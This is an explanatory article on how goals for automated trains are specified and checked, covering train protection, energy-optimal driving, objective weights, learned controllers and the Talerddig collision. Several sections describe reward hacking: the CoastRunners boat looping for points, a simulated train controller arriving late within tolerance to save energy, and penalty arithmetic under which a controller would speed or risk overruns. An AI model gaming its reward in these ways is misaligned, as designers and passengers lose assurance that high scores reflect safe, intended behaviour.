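# Specifying and checking the goals of autonomous train control

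## How automated trains are controlled and why their goals are hard to state

In train automation, control systems on board, beside the track and in a control centre do some or all of a train driver's work. *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), a survey by the International Association of Public Transport (UITP), dates automated metros to 1981 and counts 60 cities that had at least one line without staff on board at the end of 2023.

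The designers of an automated railway have to specify in advance what a train should achieve, which limits it must keep to, and what should happen when something breaks. A human driver uses common sense where the rulebook has gaps, but a control system does what its designers wrote, even where they wrote it badly. Conventional systems follow rules and calculations that engineers wrote by hand. Researchers are also testing controllers that learn to drive from experience, mostly in simulation. The wording of the goal matters even more for these controllers, because nobody writes the driving behaviour itself.

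### One trip between two stations

Traffic management is the function that decides the order and routes of trains across a line or network, and which trains to hold or cancel. For example, when a metro train is at a platform with its doors closed and the train ahead is late, the control centre may hold the train at the platform for half a minute to keep the gaps between trains even. This helps people waiting further down the line but delays everyone already on board.

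To leave, the train needs a movement authority, which is permission to run as far as a stated location. Trackside equipment issues it after checking that the points are set correctly and that no other train occupies the route. On a metro with communications-based train control (CBTC), each train reports its position by radio. The authority typically ends a safe distance behind the train in front and moves forward as that train moves. On main lines, the European Train Control System (ETCS) serves the same purpose.

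Automatic train protection (ATP) is the safety-certified system that enforces speed limits and stopping points by braking the train. It continually recalculates whether the train could still stop before the end of the track it is authorised to use. In the simplest version, the stopping distance is v²/2b, where v is the speed and b is the braking rate engineers are willing to count on. At 72 km/h (20 metres per second) and a braking rate of 1 metre per second squared, the stopping distance is 200 metres. If wet leaves on the rails halve the braking rate, it doubles to 400 metres. Real systems add allowances for reaction time, gradient and errors in the measured position, but they still depend on b, and no software can guarantee the grip between wheel and rail.

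Automatic train operation (ATO) applies power, lets the train coast and brakes it to a stop at the next platform, always under the supervision of automatic train protection (ATP) (Railway News, *What is Automatic Train Operation*, 2025). ATP only sets a maximum speed. Within that limit, the train could accelerate and brake hard, or it could accelerate gently, coast, and arrive fifteen seconds later using less electricity. To choose between such runs, designers need an objective function, which is the quantity they build a controller or planner to maximise or minimise.

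ATP alone is not enough to run a railway, because a train that never leaves the platform breaks no ATP limit. ATP overrides ATO, so a mistake in the driving objective should cause delays, wasted energy or discomfort rather than deaths. That holds only for the hazards ATP covers, which are mainly excess speed and running past a stopping point, and not for hazards such as a coat caught in a door.

### Grades of Automation

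The Grade of Automation (GoA) is a scale for how much of the driver's work the control systems do. UITP developed it and the International Electrotechnical Commission adopted it in the standard IEC 62290-1, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Future issues and challenges*.

At GoA0, the lowest grade of automation, the driver ensures a safe route, a safe distance from other trains and a safe speed, watches the track, and detects and manages emergencies, according to Intelligent Transport's *Automated Metros*. At GoA1, a driver still starts and stops the train and works the doors, but a protection system catches errors such as overrunning a signal. At GoA2, automatic train operation (ATO) starts and stops the train while a driver in the cab supervises, works the doors and takes over if necessary. GoA3 trains have no driver, but an attendant operates the doors and drives in an emergency,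 according to Wikipedia's *List of driverless train systems*. GoA4 trains need no staff on board.

The scale measures only staffing. A GoA4 metro can run entirely on hand-written rules, provided that tunnels, fences and platform doors keep its surroundings simple, and a learned controller could work under a GoA2 driver's supervision. The higher the grade, the more somebody has to put in writing. A person can follow the instruction "Keep an eye on the track", but for a GoA4 train, engineers must turn it into sensors, thresholds and prescribed reactions, or change the track so that nobody needs to watch it.

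### What people want from the train

Passengers, operators, regulators and people near the track want overlapping but different things, and a control system can respond only to quantities it measures. The right-hand column below lists typical candidates for these quantities.

| What people want | Who presses for it | What a system might measure |
|---|---|---|
| No collisions or injuries | Passengers, staff, people who live beside the line or cross it, and the regulator | Speed against the limit; distance to the end of the movement authority |
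| Arrival on time | Passengers and the operator | Seconds late at each station |
| A comfortable ride | Passengers, above all those standing | Acceleration, and how abruptly it changes |
| Low energy use | The operator, who pays for the electricity | Kilowatt-hours per trip |
| Access for everyone | Disabled passengers, people with prams or luggage, the regulator | Stopping error at the platform; how long the doors stay open |
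| Help when something goes wrong | Passengers, emergency services, the regulator | Seconds until someone answers an alarm |

Operators themselves name some of these goals. *Waldenburg Railway becomes first Swiss line to operate semi-automated GoA2 trains* (Higgins, 2026) reports that the chief technical officer of the Swiss company BLT promised more uniform and energy-efficient running, fewer delays and no early departures when the company introduced GoA2 on the line. Fortune's *The transit world is where innovation goes to die* (2026) describes an American dispute over safety and over whether labour savings justify the high initial cost of driverless trains.

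The goals also conflict. If a wheelchair user needs ten more seconds at the door, waiting makes the train ten seconds late. A driver can look down the platform and decide whether to wait, but with an automated train someone has to decide in advance how much delay to accept in all such cases.

### Proxies and reward hacking

Every entry in the right-hand column of the table is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the outcome people want. Delay in seconds is a decent proxy for a good journey, but it fails when a train leaves on time and strands twenty people on the platform.

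Proxies are particularly risky in reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error. The designer supplies a reward function, which is an objective function that scores each step, and training searches for behaviour that raises the total score. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe a program trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. They had assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. Instead, the program steered in circles in a lagoon and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire and rammed other boats, but scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

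This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the written reward in a way its designer did not want. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes it from negative side effects, where the objective covers one task and leaves out the rest of the world, so the system is not penalized for damage elsewhere. The paper classes both as errors in the objective itself, which would do harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", so a better learning algorithm would not fix them.

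On a railway, a reward that leaves out something important seems a more likely fault than a controller that finds an ingenious way to exploit its reward. A reward based only on punctuality and energy use gives no weight to a standing passenger's balance, so a controller could throw her off her feet while still scoring well. Conventional automatic train operation (ATO) can have the same omission, since engineers choose its proxies in much the same way, but a hand-written rule does not search for unintended ways to score well.

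### Assumptions, specification, requirement

Requirements engineers, who work out what a system has to accomplish before anyone builds it, have a compact method for finding where a written goal differs from the intended one. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) develops the method using a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. A requirement is a wish about the world, in this case that nobody should enter without paying. A specification describes how the machine behaves at its boundary with the world, and may mention only events that the machine shares with its surroundings. The turnstile's computer can register a coin or a push on the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. A programmer cannot implement the requirement as stated, because the computer cannot register that a visitor has entered.

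What bridges the gap is knowledge of the turnstile that holds whatever the computer does. Nobody can enter without first pushing the barrier, and nobody can push the barrier while it is locked. With those two facts, rules about coins and locks are enough to control entry. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, give the general form:

D, S ⊢ R

Here D stands for the domain assumptions, which are statements about the world that the specification relies on. S is the specification, R is the requirement, and ⊢ means that what is on its right follows from what is on its left. *From Worlds to Machines*, by van Lamsweerde, also requires the statements on the left to be consistent with each other, a condition that is easy to overlook. Without it the formula is useless, because anything follows from a contradiction.

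Godfrey and colleagues also work through a railway case in which the gate must be down whenever a train is in a level crossing. Under the specification, the gate must start lowering when an approaching train is 200 metres away. This alone doesn't guarantee the requirement, but it does if we also assume that the gate comes down within 10 seconds and that trains take longer than 10 seconds to cover 200 metres, which means they run slower than 72 km/h.

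Suppose the railway now raises the line speed to 90 km/h but keeps the 200 metres unchanged. A train covers that distance in 8 seconds and reaches the crossing while the gate is still moving, so the specification no longer ensures that the requirement is met. This kind of error is the easiest to deal with, because anyone who redoes the derivation with the new speed will find the problem and can fix it by starting the gate when the train is 250 metres away.

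A false assumption is harder to catch. If ice slows the gate to 15 seconds, every step of the argument remains valid, but the road is still open when the train arrives. The standard example is an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in the rain. According to Godfrey and colleagues, its control logic allowed reverse thrust only when sensors detected turning wheels. The designers had assumed that wheels turn if and only if an aircraft is moving along the runway. The aircraft moved over a film of water without its wheels turning, so the pilot could not engage reverse thrust and the aircraft overshot. Van Lamsweerde writes only that the incident might have resulted from this assumption. Trains that measure speed by counting wheel turns are similarly vulnerable when their wheels slide.

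A requirement can also be wrong. "The gate is down when the train is in the crossing" holds even if a car is trapped between the gates. Godfrey and colleagues raise this problem, asking whether cars and pedestrians have time to clear the crossing and whether the descending gate might get in their way. A proof can't expose this kind of error because it takes R as given, so somebody has to compare R with what people wanted.

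Requirements often fall short of the real goal for good reasons. In Jackson and Zave's example, a zoo wants anyone who has paid to be able to enter. They point out that no machine can strictly guarantee this, because a queue or a police cordon might block the way. They settle for a weaker requirement, that the machine will not prevent entry. A railway does the same when it replaces "passengers reach work on time" with "the train departs within so many seconds of the timetable". Engineers can build and test against the weaker statement, and from then on it tends to be treated as the goal.

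The formula also shows what changes when a train no longer has a driver. Van Lamsweerde separates assumptions about nature from expectations, which are assumptions about how people will behave that the machine cannot enforce. At GoA2, many expectations rest on one trained driver, who is expected to notice smoke or a child too close to the platform edge. At GoA4, those expectations have to move to the specification, control room staff or passengers.

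With learned controllers, S becomes uncertain as well. Godfrey and colleagues point out that D and R are only ever approximations because they describe the real world, and that for learned systems the specification is informal too. Engineers can test how often such a controller behaves as described, but these tests do not prove that it must.

### What runs in late 2026

Unattended metros are now ordinary public transport. At the end of 2023, UITP counted 2,279 km of GoA4 lines, up 75 percent since 2020, which made up 11 percent of the world's metro length. Shanghai had the longest network, at 174 km, and six more lines opened in Riyadh in 2025. Operators also convert old lines. During the conversion of Paris Line 4, unattended trains ran among trains that still had drivers, according to Railway Gazette's *Rail automation news*. In the United States, by contrast, Fortune reports that almost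 every transit system still requires an operator on board, including Washington's, which has only recently gone back to automatic driving. Honolulu's elevated line is the main exception.

Outside metros, most automated passenger trains still have a driver. The Waldenburg Railway, a 13-kilometre regional line between Liestal and Waldenburg, has run at GoA2 since early 2026 with the approval of the Swiss Federal Office of Transport. According to Higgins, the driver authorises departure once the doors have closed, and Stadler's CBTC system then controls the speed, coordinates with the level crossings and stops the train at the next station. The driver watches and can intervene. BLT plans to add unattended movements, but only inside its depot.

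Much of the evidence from main lines comes from track trials. *Siemens delivers first Nordic ATO over ETCS mainline trial in Finland* (Higgins, 2026) reports that Siemens demonstrated GoA2 running with ATO over ETCS on 19 km of route, and that the train stopped within 30 to 80 centimetres of its target from speeds of up to 100 km/h. This was a supplier's demonstration, and the report does not give the number of runs.

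Driverless passenger trains on main lines are further off. Europe's Rail (2024), the European Union's rail research partnership, reported successful tests of remote driving past an unprotected level crossing and in response to an obstacle. Its project on GoA3 and GoA4 ended in June 2026 with demonstrators, and a separate project, AutomatedTrain, carried out a test in September. Copenhagen plans to go further, with a €270 million contract to equip its self-contained 170 km suburban network for GoA4, according to Railway Gazette's *Infrastructure news*. The large driverless railway already operating outside cities is Rio Tinto's 1,700 km iron ore network in Western Australia.

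It is harder to establish whether any passenger railway lets a learned controller drive. UITP's survey and the reports from Waldenburg and Finland do not mention one, but this is weak evidence that none is in use, because trade reports seldom describe the algorithm inside an ATO system. Most published results for learned driving come from simulation, where the domain assumptions hold because the researchers programmed them in.

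## The driving objective: time, energy, comfort and stopping accuracy

The timetable usually sets how long a train has between two stations. ATO designers have traditionally chosen the run that uses the least energy within that time. Mathematicians have worked on this problem since the 1960s and have found an unusually precise answer, but their objective function omits much of what passengers value in a journey.

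### Least energy in a fixed time

In the classical problem, a train starts from rest, covers a fixed distance and stops at the next station after a fixed time T. Howlett (1990), in *An optimal strategy for the control of a train*, credits this formulation to Milroy, who worked on it in 1977–78. Howlett, Kapsis and Pudney (2026), in *Optimal driving strategies for a fleet of trains*, describe the motion of each kilogram of train by

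dv/dt = u − b − r(v) + g(x)

Here v is the speed, u the traction force, b the braking force, r(v) the resistance, which grows with speed, and g(x) the pull of gravity on a slope at position x. The control system chooses u and b. The quantity to minimise is the traction energy

J = ∫ u·v dt, from time 0 to time T

because force times speed is power, and adding up power over the journey gives energy. Speed limits enter as constraints, which ATP enforces.

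The problem accounts for passengers only through the journey time T. *The cost–time curve for an optimal train journey on level track* (Albrecht, Howlett and Pudney, 2016) proves that the minimum energy keeps falling as T increases, so without a fixed T, minimising energy would make the train run extremely slowly. The table shows some journeys from the paper's 2 km example, with the energy converted for a 200-tonne train. The example train has modest power and gentle brakes, and recovers no energy when it brakes.

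| Journey time | Energy per kilogram | Energy for 200 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 154.95 s (quickest possible) | 259 J | 14.4 kWh |
| 155.07 s | 244 J | 13.6 kWh |
| 160.29 s | 174 J | 9.7 kWh |
| 175.15 s | 118 J | 6.5 kWh |
| 205.94 s | 74 J | 4.1 kWh |
| 561.46 s | 16 J | 0.9 kWh |

Allowing five seconds more than the minimum running time cuts energy use by a third. Shaving off the last 0.12 seconds to reach that minimum takes 6 percent more energy.

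### Four driving modes

Pontryagin's maximum principle, a result from optimal control theory, replaces a search over whole journeys with a choice at each moment by attaching a value to every quantity that changes during the journey. The most important of these here is the value of speed, p, which is the energy the train would save later, per unit of speed, if it were going slightly faster now. Gaining that speed takes energy in proportion to the train's current speed, v, because applying the same force takes more power at higher speeds.

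In the expression that the principle tells us to maximise, the part containing the controls is

(p − v)·u − p·b

Both u and b appear only as simple multiples, so the best choice is nearly always all or nothing:

- If p is greater than v, extra speed is worth more than it costs, and the train uses full power.
- If p equals v, the train uses just enough power to hold its speed.
- If p lies between zero and v, extra speed is worth something but less than its price, so the train coasts.
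- If p is negative, speed has become a burden because the train must soon stop, and it brakes fully.

The train can hold only one particular speed in this way on level track, because the power needed to overcome resistance rises more and more steeply with speed. A long journey therefore consists of full power, holding, coasting and full braking, in that order. On a short journey, the train starts to coast before it reaches the holding speed. The train also departs from this pattern on steep hills, going to full power shortly before a climb and coasting down a descent. Where the speed limit is lower than the strategy's speed, the train follows the limit.

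Milroy derived this pattern without a full proof, and Howlett later proved it for level track. *The key principles of optimal train control* (Albrecht, Howlett and colleagues, 2016) proves that a single best strategy also exists on track with steep gradients.

The best driving strategy depends on the domain assumptions. Pudney (2023), in *Energy-Efficient Driving for a Single Train*, counts five driving modes, because a modern train can also brake with its motors and recover some of the energy. If it could recover all of that energy, the best strategy would not include coasting. Janickas's master's thesis (2026), *Development of a Neural Network for Optimal Train Power Control*, cites work by Nold and colleagues in which full power is no longer the best choice at high speed once the model represents the traction equipment in more detail.

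The theory is used daily, mostly to advise human drivers. According to Howlett and colleagues, all drivers at the French operator SNCF have had an app based on it since 2017, and major British operators use the same underlying system. They report that it saves 5 to 15 percent of energy costs and improves punctuality. These figures should be read with some caution, because their research group developed the system and they do not describe the driving it was compared with.

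### The price of a second

The same mathematics gives a price for time. Suppose each second of the journey costs µ joules per kilogram of train. Covering one metre at speed v takes 1/v seconds, and overcoming resistance takes r(v) joules per kilogram, so the full cost of a metre is

µ/v + r(v)

Driving faster reduces the first part and increases the second. The best holding speed minimizes their sum. A higher µ makes the train go faster, and a designer can adjust this number, which mathematicians call a multiplier, until the train arrives exactly on time. Albrecht and colleagues show that µ is also the slope of the energy curve, or the energy saved by allowing one more second.

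The trade-off is easier to check by hand in a simpler example, with a 200-tonne train on a 2 km run that accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s², with no resistance and no energy recovery. Without resistance, coasting is the same as holding speed, so the train uses only the energy needed to reach its top speed, ½mv².

With a top speed of 20 m/s, the train spends 20 seconds accelerating and 20 seconds braking, and covers 200 metres in each phase. The remaining 1,600 metres take 80 seconds, for a total of 120 seconds and 11.1 kWh. With a top speed of 16 m/s, the run takes 141 seconds and 7.1 kWh. The slower run takes 21 seconds longer and saves 4 kWh, an average of about 0.19 kWh for each extra second. The saving per extra second falls from 0.28 kWh near 20 m/s to 0.13 kWh near 16 m/s.

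If electricity costs €0.15 per kWh and passengers value their time at €10 an hour, the slower run saves the operator €0.60. It also delays 500 passengers by 21 seconds each, a total of almost three hours, worth €29. An objective based only on energy would count the saving but not the delay.

The exact prices hardly matter for a full train, because even if passengers' time were worth half as much, their loss would still be more than twenty times the energy saving. The number of passengers matters more, and with about ten on board, the loss equals the saving. Under an objective that counted passengers' time, a crowded train would therefore run as fast as the speed limit allowed and a nearly empty one would run more slowly, whereas a fixed timetable gives both the same running time. A planner may still have good reason to allow the extra 21 seconds, but to help late trains catch up rather than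 to save energy.

The run that uses the least energy doesn't always minimise the operator's own costs. Electricity companies pay large customers to use less at peak times, and Howlett and colleagues calculate the effect on a 60 km, 40-minute journey with a ten-minute peak in the middle. The least-energy run holds a speed of 26.7 m/s and uses 2,541 joules per kilogram. To draw no power during the peak, the train would speed up to 34.6 m/s beforehand and then coast down to 14.6 m/s. It would arrive at the same time but use 6 percent more energy, and the operator would still save money if the payment were large enough.

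### Comfort, punctuality and stopping accuracy

Full power followed by full braking is hard on standing passengers. Designers usually represent comfort by acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Jerk matters because people can lean against a steady push but stumble when the push is sudden. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025), a study of road vehicles, cites research by De Winkel and colleagues that found a strong linear correlation between jerk and how people rate a ride.

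A designer can handle jerk with a constraint, which forbids jerk above a threshold and ignores it below, or with a weighted term, which penalises all jerk but allows more of it if that saves enough time or energy. Setting the threshold requires a judgement about passengers, and published values differ widely. *Smart Train Operation Algorithms based on Expert Knowledge and Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2020) starts counting jerk at 0.30 m/s³. *Automatic Train Operation Speed Profile Optimization and Tracking* (Zhu, Pu and colleagues, 2020) accepts up to 1.5 m/s³, five times as much, and describes the result as comfortable.

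Stopping accuracy matters most where platform doors have to line up with train doors. Zhu and colleagues allow an error of 25 centimetres, and all ten of their simulated runs stopped within 20 centimetres of the target. The train in the Finnish track trial missed by more than 25 centimetres, so it would have failed this test, although a station without platform doors may not need such precision.

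Punctuality also needs a tolerance, because no train arrives at exactly time T. Zhu and colleagues allow five seconds either way, and Zhou and colleagues allow three. Lateness within the tolerance is not penalized, so a controller can save energy by using it up. Zhou and colleagues saw this in a simulation where they changed the track's gradients. One of their controllers used less energy than it had on the original track, which they attributed mainly to its arriving two seconds late. They counted the run as punctual. A train that lost two seconds on each of ten consecutive sections would end up 20 seconds late, even though every section would count as punctual.

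### Adding seconds to joules

Once an objective covers several goals, somebody has to decide how they trade against each other. The commonest method is a weighted sum:

cost = energy + w₁ × seconds late + w₂ × jerk + w₃ × stopping error

Joules and seconds cannot be added directly, so each weight has to convert one unit into another. In the worked example, w₁ could be 0.19 kWh per second, which is roughly the extra energy the train uses to arrive one second earlier, or about 9 kWh per second, which is what the time of 500 passengers is worth at the assumed prices. Both values make the units match and the formula looks the same with either, but only the second takes the passengers' time into account.

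Zhu and colleagues present putting the objectives in the same units as a technical step. They convert lateness, stopping error and discomfort into penalties based on the energy needed to correct them. This gives a single number to minimise, but it weights lateness by the energy the railway would use to avoid it and leaves out the delay's effect on passengers. In simulation on a 1 km section in Beijing, their method used about 16 percent less energy than a run without it, though they do not give that run's journey time.

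Another common approach is to divide each term by its largest possible value, so that all of them lie between 0 and 1. Putting the terms on a similar scale helps an optimiser, but the worst possible jerk and the worst possible delay then count as equally bad unless someone adds weights again.

A strict priority ordering avoids the need for exchange rates between goals. The designer ranks the goals, for example stopping accuracy first, then journey time, comfort and energy, and a lower goal matters only when runs tie on every goal above it. This suits limits that nobody should trade away, but it works badly for quantities that vary smoothly, because exact ties almost never happen. With journey time ranked above energy, the train in the table would use the extra 6 percent of energy to save 0.12 seconds. Designers can treat small differences as ties, but then they have to choose a tolerance,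 and the controller may run as late as that tolerance allows.

Designers can also keep the goals separate and calculate every undominated run, meaning one that no other run beats on one goal without doing worse on another. All the rows in the table are undominated. A run in the worked example that took 141 seconds and used 9 kWh would not be, because the train can make the same journey in the same time with 7.1 kWh. A person then chooses from the set, after seeing how much each second saved worsens the results on other goals. With four or five goals, however, the set becomes too large to review. A weighted sum can miss some undominated runs whatever the weights are, particularly where outcomes change in jumps, as when passengers either catch a connection or miss it.

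For time and energy, the curve seems the better tool, since a planner can draw it and an operator can argue about it. Weights are hard to avoid when a controller has to act many times a second, but designers should then at least publish them as exchange rates, so that someone who knows no control theory can object that a second is valued too low.

### What learned controllers took over

Researchers built the rewards for reinforcement learning from the same terms. In *Intelligent Train Operation Algorithms for Subway by Expert System and Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Chen and Li (2014) used data from Beijing's Yizhuang Line to simulate one controller that followed rules drawn from expert knowledge and another that learned by trial and error. Both used less energy and kept better time than the best manual driving in the data, and the learning controller saved about 10 percent more energy than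 the rule-based one.

Zhou and colleagues simulated a 1,280-metre section of the same line. Their reward subtracts 0.13 points for each joule per kilogram, 10 for each unit of jerk above the threshold, 70 for each second early or late on arrival, 30 for every time step after the planned arrival and 400 for passing the stopping point. One second of error on arrival therefore counts as much as 538 joules per kilogram (70 divided by 0.13), more than the 532 that one of their controllers used on the entire run. They say they chose the weights to meet the system's requirements and do not discuss what the weights imply about the value of a second.

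With 101 seconds planned for the trip, their two controllers used 9.4 and 11.7 percent less energy than the best manual run and roughly halved the jerk score. When they allowed 115 seconds, one controller used 6.1 percent more energy than the human driver. They also tested a version of Yin and colleagues' learner, which used 1.7 percent more energy than the best manual run at 101 seconds, although the original paper had reported a saving. These percentages depend on the track section, the time allowed and how energy is measured.

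Zhou and colleagues measure energy use by multiplying speed by the size of the acceleration, ignoring its sign, so braking counts as consumption. But braking draws no traction power, and on many trains it returns some. The reported savings are therefore in a proxy for energy use, and the savings in metered electricity might differ. *Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026) examines the same shortcut in electric road vehicles and notes that it discourages the braking that recovers energy. The paper compares it with a signed term, which adds power drawn and subtracts power returned.

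Recent work on trains still relies on the familiar goals. Janickas trained a controller to drive a simulated freight train, using punctuality and energy as goals, and found that it used less energy than basic driving strategies. In *Practical Intelligent Automatic Train Operations which Optimize Switching Times Autonomously*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) let the controller set its own control parameters as it detects conflicts between goals. They count the end of periodic adjustments by human experts as an advantage. This saves work, but it also removes an opportunity for a person to notice that the trade-off has gone wrong. They report applying the method to "the real-world case" of Xi'an Metro Line 9, which could mean trains in passenger service or a simulation built from the line's data. It is therefore still unclear whether any railway lets a learned controller drive passenger trains.

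Research on buses shows two directions that train designers could take. *PriEco-DRL* (2026) adds up small penalties for time, jerk and harsh braking, and keeps them simple so that tuning them does not destabilise training. This is sensible, but the weights then partly reflect what keeps training stable. *Deploying Robust Decision Support Systems for Transit Headway Control* (2025) describes a learner that decides when to hold a vehicle at a stop. Its reward is based on the time that individual simulated passengers spend waiting and riding. This is much closer to what passengers want than energy use is, though designers must still decide how to weigh a minute at the stop against a minute on board.

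### Learning the objective from drivers

Because weights are hard to choose, designers could try to take them from people who already drive well. The simplest way is to write down what drivers do. Zhu and colleagues use a table of 49 rules that imitates a driver correcting the train's speed. Zhou and colleagues took several rules from earlier studies and driving experience. For example, a train should not switch straight from power to braking except in special circumstances, and it should accelerate at no more than 0.6 m/s² when it sets off. Their software checks each action the learner proposes and changes any that break the rules. Some of the comfort in their results therefore comes from the rules, and a reader cannot tell how much comes from the reward.

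Imitation learning trains a controller to reproduce recorded driving without specifying rules. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the goal behind that driving by searching for a reward under which it would have been the best choice. Learning from recorded driving is attractive because a good driver balances comfort against delay without stating a weight for either.

However, the recordings capture more than this skill. Drivers respond to their employer's rules and to the penalties for running late, and they may brake early out of habit formed on older trains. They can also do well on one objective and poorly on another. The best manual run that Zhou and colleagues found had about twice the jerk score of their learned controllers, so a system trained to copy that run would also copy its jolts.

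Designers can also easily mistake a restriction for a preference. Suppose a driver on a long, level section holds 25 m/s (90 km/h). With the resistance figures from Albrecht and colleagues' example, the holding-speed formula implies that the driver values a second at about 0.09 kWh for a 200-tonne train. But if 90 km/h is the speed limit, the driver might have gone faster without it. In that case, the inferred value of time would be too low, and the controller might stay at 90 km/h after the railway had raised the limit. Designers can reduce this risk by including speed limits in the data, but they can't include a restriction nobody recorded, such as a supervisor's advice to drive slowly past a certain depot.

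Good drivers seldom approach a platform much too fast, so their recordings also contain few examples of how to recover from it. A controller trained on these recordings therefore has little to imitate if it approaches too fast, which is when examples would be most useful.

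## Safety as a limit: train protection and shields

A train that approaches a junction too fast has to slow down in time, whatever its controller learned from recordings. Railways use automatic train protection (ATP) for this, which enforces speed limits and stopping points regardless of lateness or energy use. Researchers have built similar components, called shields, around learned controllers. A shield checks each command and replaces the unsafe ones.

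### Why safety is not one of the weights

A designer could instead add a penalty for speeding to the weighted sum. Suppose the controller loses 15 points for each second of lateness, the speed limit is 20 m/s and the train is running late. In ten seconds at 22 m/s, the train covers 220 metres, which would take 11 seconds at the limit. Speeding therefore saves one second, or 15 points. If the penalty is below 1.5 points per second, the controller loses less than 15 points for those ten seconds of speeding, so it scores higher by breaking the limit.

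Raising the penalty to 2 points per second fixes this case but leaves a worse one. At 24 m/s, the train saves a fifth of a second every second, which is worth 3 points, so speeding again gains more points than it loses. The controller would then either keep to the limit or break it badly. A speeding penalty that grows with the excess speed avoids this, but someone has to recalculate it whenever the penalty for lateness changes.

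Penalties for rare accidents are even harder to set. Suppose the penalty for running past the end of the movement authority is 10,000 points. A controller built to maximise its average score multiplies that penalty by its probability, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of an overrun lowers the average by one point. Arriving a tenth of a second earlier adds 1.5 points, so the controller would take the risk. The reward that Zhou and colleagues used in simulation deducts 400 points for passing the stopping point, slightly less than for arriving six seconds early. That may be reasonable when a train misses a platform, but not when it runs onto a junction occupied by another train.

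With a hard limit, the designer first rules out every command that could lead to a violation, and the controller uses the objective function to choose among the rest. No amount of saved time can then justify an overrun. Railways still trade safety against capacity, but engineers do this in advance when they choose the safety margins, which stay the same even if a train is running late.

Keeping the limit in a separate system also makes it easier to check. Engineers can adjust how a train coasts or how heavily its controller weights punctuality without recertifying the protection system. ATP intervenes in the same way whether a driver, a hand-written program or a learned controller made the mistake.

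### From measured position to emergency brake

ERA's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020), a guide from the European Union's railway agency, compares ATP to a parachute. ETCS has no brakes of its own. It works out when braking has to begin and, if nobody has acted by then, commands the train's brakes. The calculation has five parts:

1. **Position and speed.** Equipment on the train measures how far and how fast it has travelled, typically by counting wheel turns, and corrects the position when it passes beacons in the track. Because these measurements contain errors, the computer assumes that the train may be further forward and moving faster than measured.
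2. **Movement authority.** The trackside equipment sends the point where the authority ends, along with the speed limits and slopes ahead.
3. **Braking curve.** Working back from the stopping point, the computer finds the highest speed at each location from which the emergency brake could still stop the train in time. It combines the braking rate that engineers guarantee at each speed with the effect of the slope at each location.
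4. **Warning.** The driver first sees an indication that it is time to brake. If the train then exceeds the permitted speed, a more prominent display and a sound give the driver a second chance.
5. **Intervention.** If the driver does not respond, the computer commands the brakes. Some trains apply the ordinary service brake first, because frequent emergency braking can damage both train and track.

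The computer has to intervene well before the train reaches the braking curve, because brakes take time to build up force. Several times a second, it calculates how far the train would travel in that time, allowing for any measured acceleration.

Suppose a train is travelling at 80 km/h (22.2 m/s) and its brakes need 2 seconds to take full effect. It covers 44 metres during the delay. At a braking rate of 1.0 m/s², it needs another 247 metres to stop, for a total of 291 metres. If the true speed is 82 km/h, the total rises to 305 metres, so a measurement error of just 2 km/h adds 14 metres. A warning four seconds before intervention would have to come 89 metres earlier, about 380 metres from the stopping point.

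If the braking rate is only 0.5 m/s², the train needs 538 metres to stop. A computer that expected 1.0 m/s² would command the brakes 291 metres from the stopping point, as designed, and the train would run 247 metres past it.

### The guarantee depends on grip

The reliability target for ETCS equipment is no more than one dangerous failure in a billion hours. ERA warns that this target covers only the equipment's failure to command the brakes when it should, given the information it receives. It does not cover whether the train then slows down as predicted, and the safety of the whole railway relies heavily on that.

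Engineers multiply the nominal braking rate by correction factors to get a rate they can count on. For example, a nominal rate of 1.25 m/s² and a factor of 0.8 give 1.0 m/s². For dry rails, they can calculate the factor from the known variation in brake parts and choose how confident they want to be that an emergency stop will achieve the rate. Wet rails are much harder to model, so engineers get a second factor from field tests at a reference level of reduced grip. The reference level is therefore a domain assumption, and a real rail can be more slippery.

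*Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig, Powys* (2026), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes an example from Wales on 21 October 2024. A passenger train was due to stop in a passing loop on a mostly single-track line. The signalling system supervised the train continuously, and the train was already braking as it approached, but it slid through the loop onto the single track beyond and hit an oncoming train about 1,080 metres past its intended stopping position. One passenger died, and four people were seriously injured.

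Grip before the loop was low, but not unusually low for that place in October. The train had two systems for dropping sand on the rails to improve grip, but the automatic one did not work, probably because of electrical faults, and the driver did not activate the manual one. The train also approached too fast for the available grip. Beyond the loop, the track ran steeply downhill and was exceptionally slippery, so the train did not slow down even with its brakes applied.

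RAIB names a mismatch between two sets of safety assumptions as a possible underlying factor. The signalling system's safety model assumed that trains would brake at a predictable rate regardless of grip. Continuous supervision of trains allowed smaller safety margins, which made the railway more dependent on the sanding equipment. RAIB found no evidence that any of the railway companies directly involved had recognised this. In the formula D, S ⊢ R, the specification S relied on a domain assumption in D that was false that evening.

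Longer margins would help on moderately slippery rails, but they reduce capacity. In the example above, planning for 0.5 m/s² instead of 1.0 m/s² adds 247 metres to the stopping distance, or about 11 seconds at 80 km/h. Adding 11 seconds to a two-minute interval between trains would cut capacity from 30 trains an hour to about 27. No margin is long enough for a train that doesn't slow down, because v²/2b grows without limit as b approaches zero. Railways therefore also have to treat the rails, maintain sanding equipment and plan for overruns. RAIB recommends improvements to all three.

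A more targeted approach is to tell the system where the rails are slippery. Users of ERA's braking-curve calculator can enter one area of reduced adhesion as part of the track data, according to its handbook (ERA, 2024). This helps only if someone knows about the area in advance. At a conference workshop, Marek and Bartholomeus (2024) still listed better handling of adhesion as an open question for ETCS.

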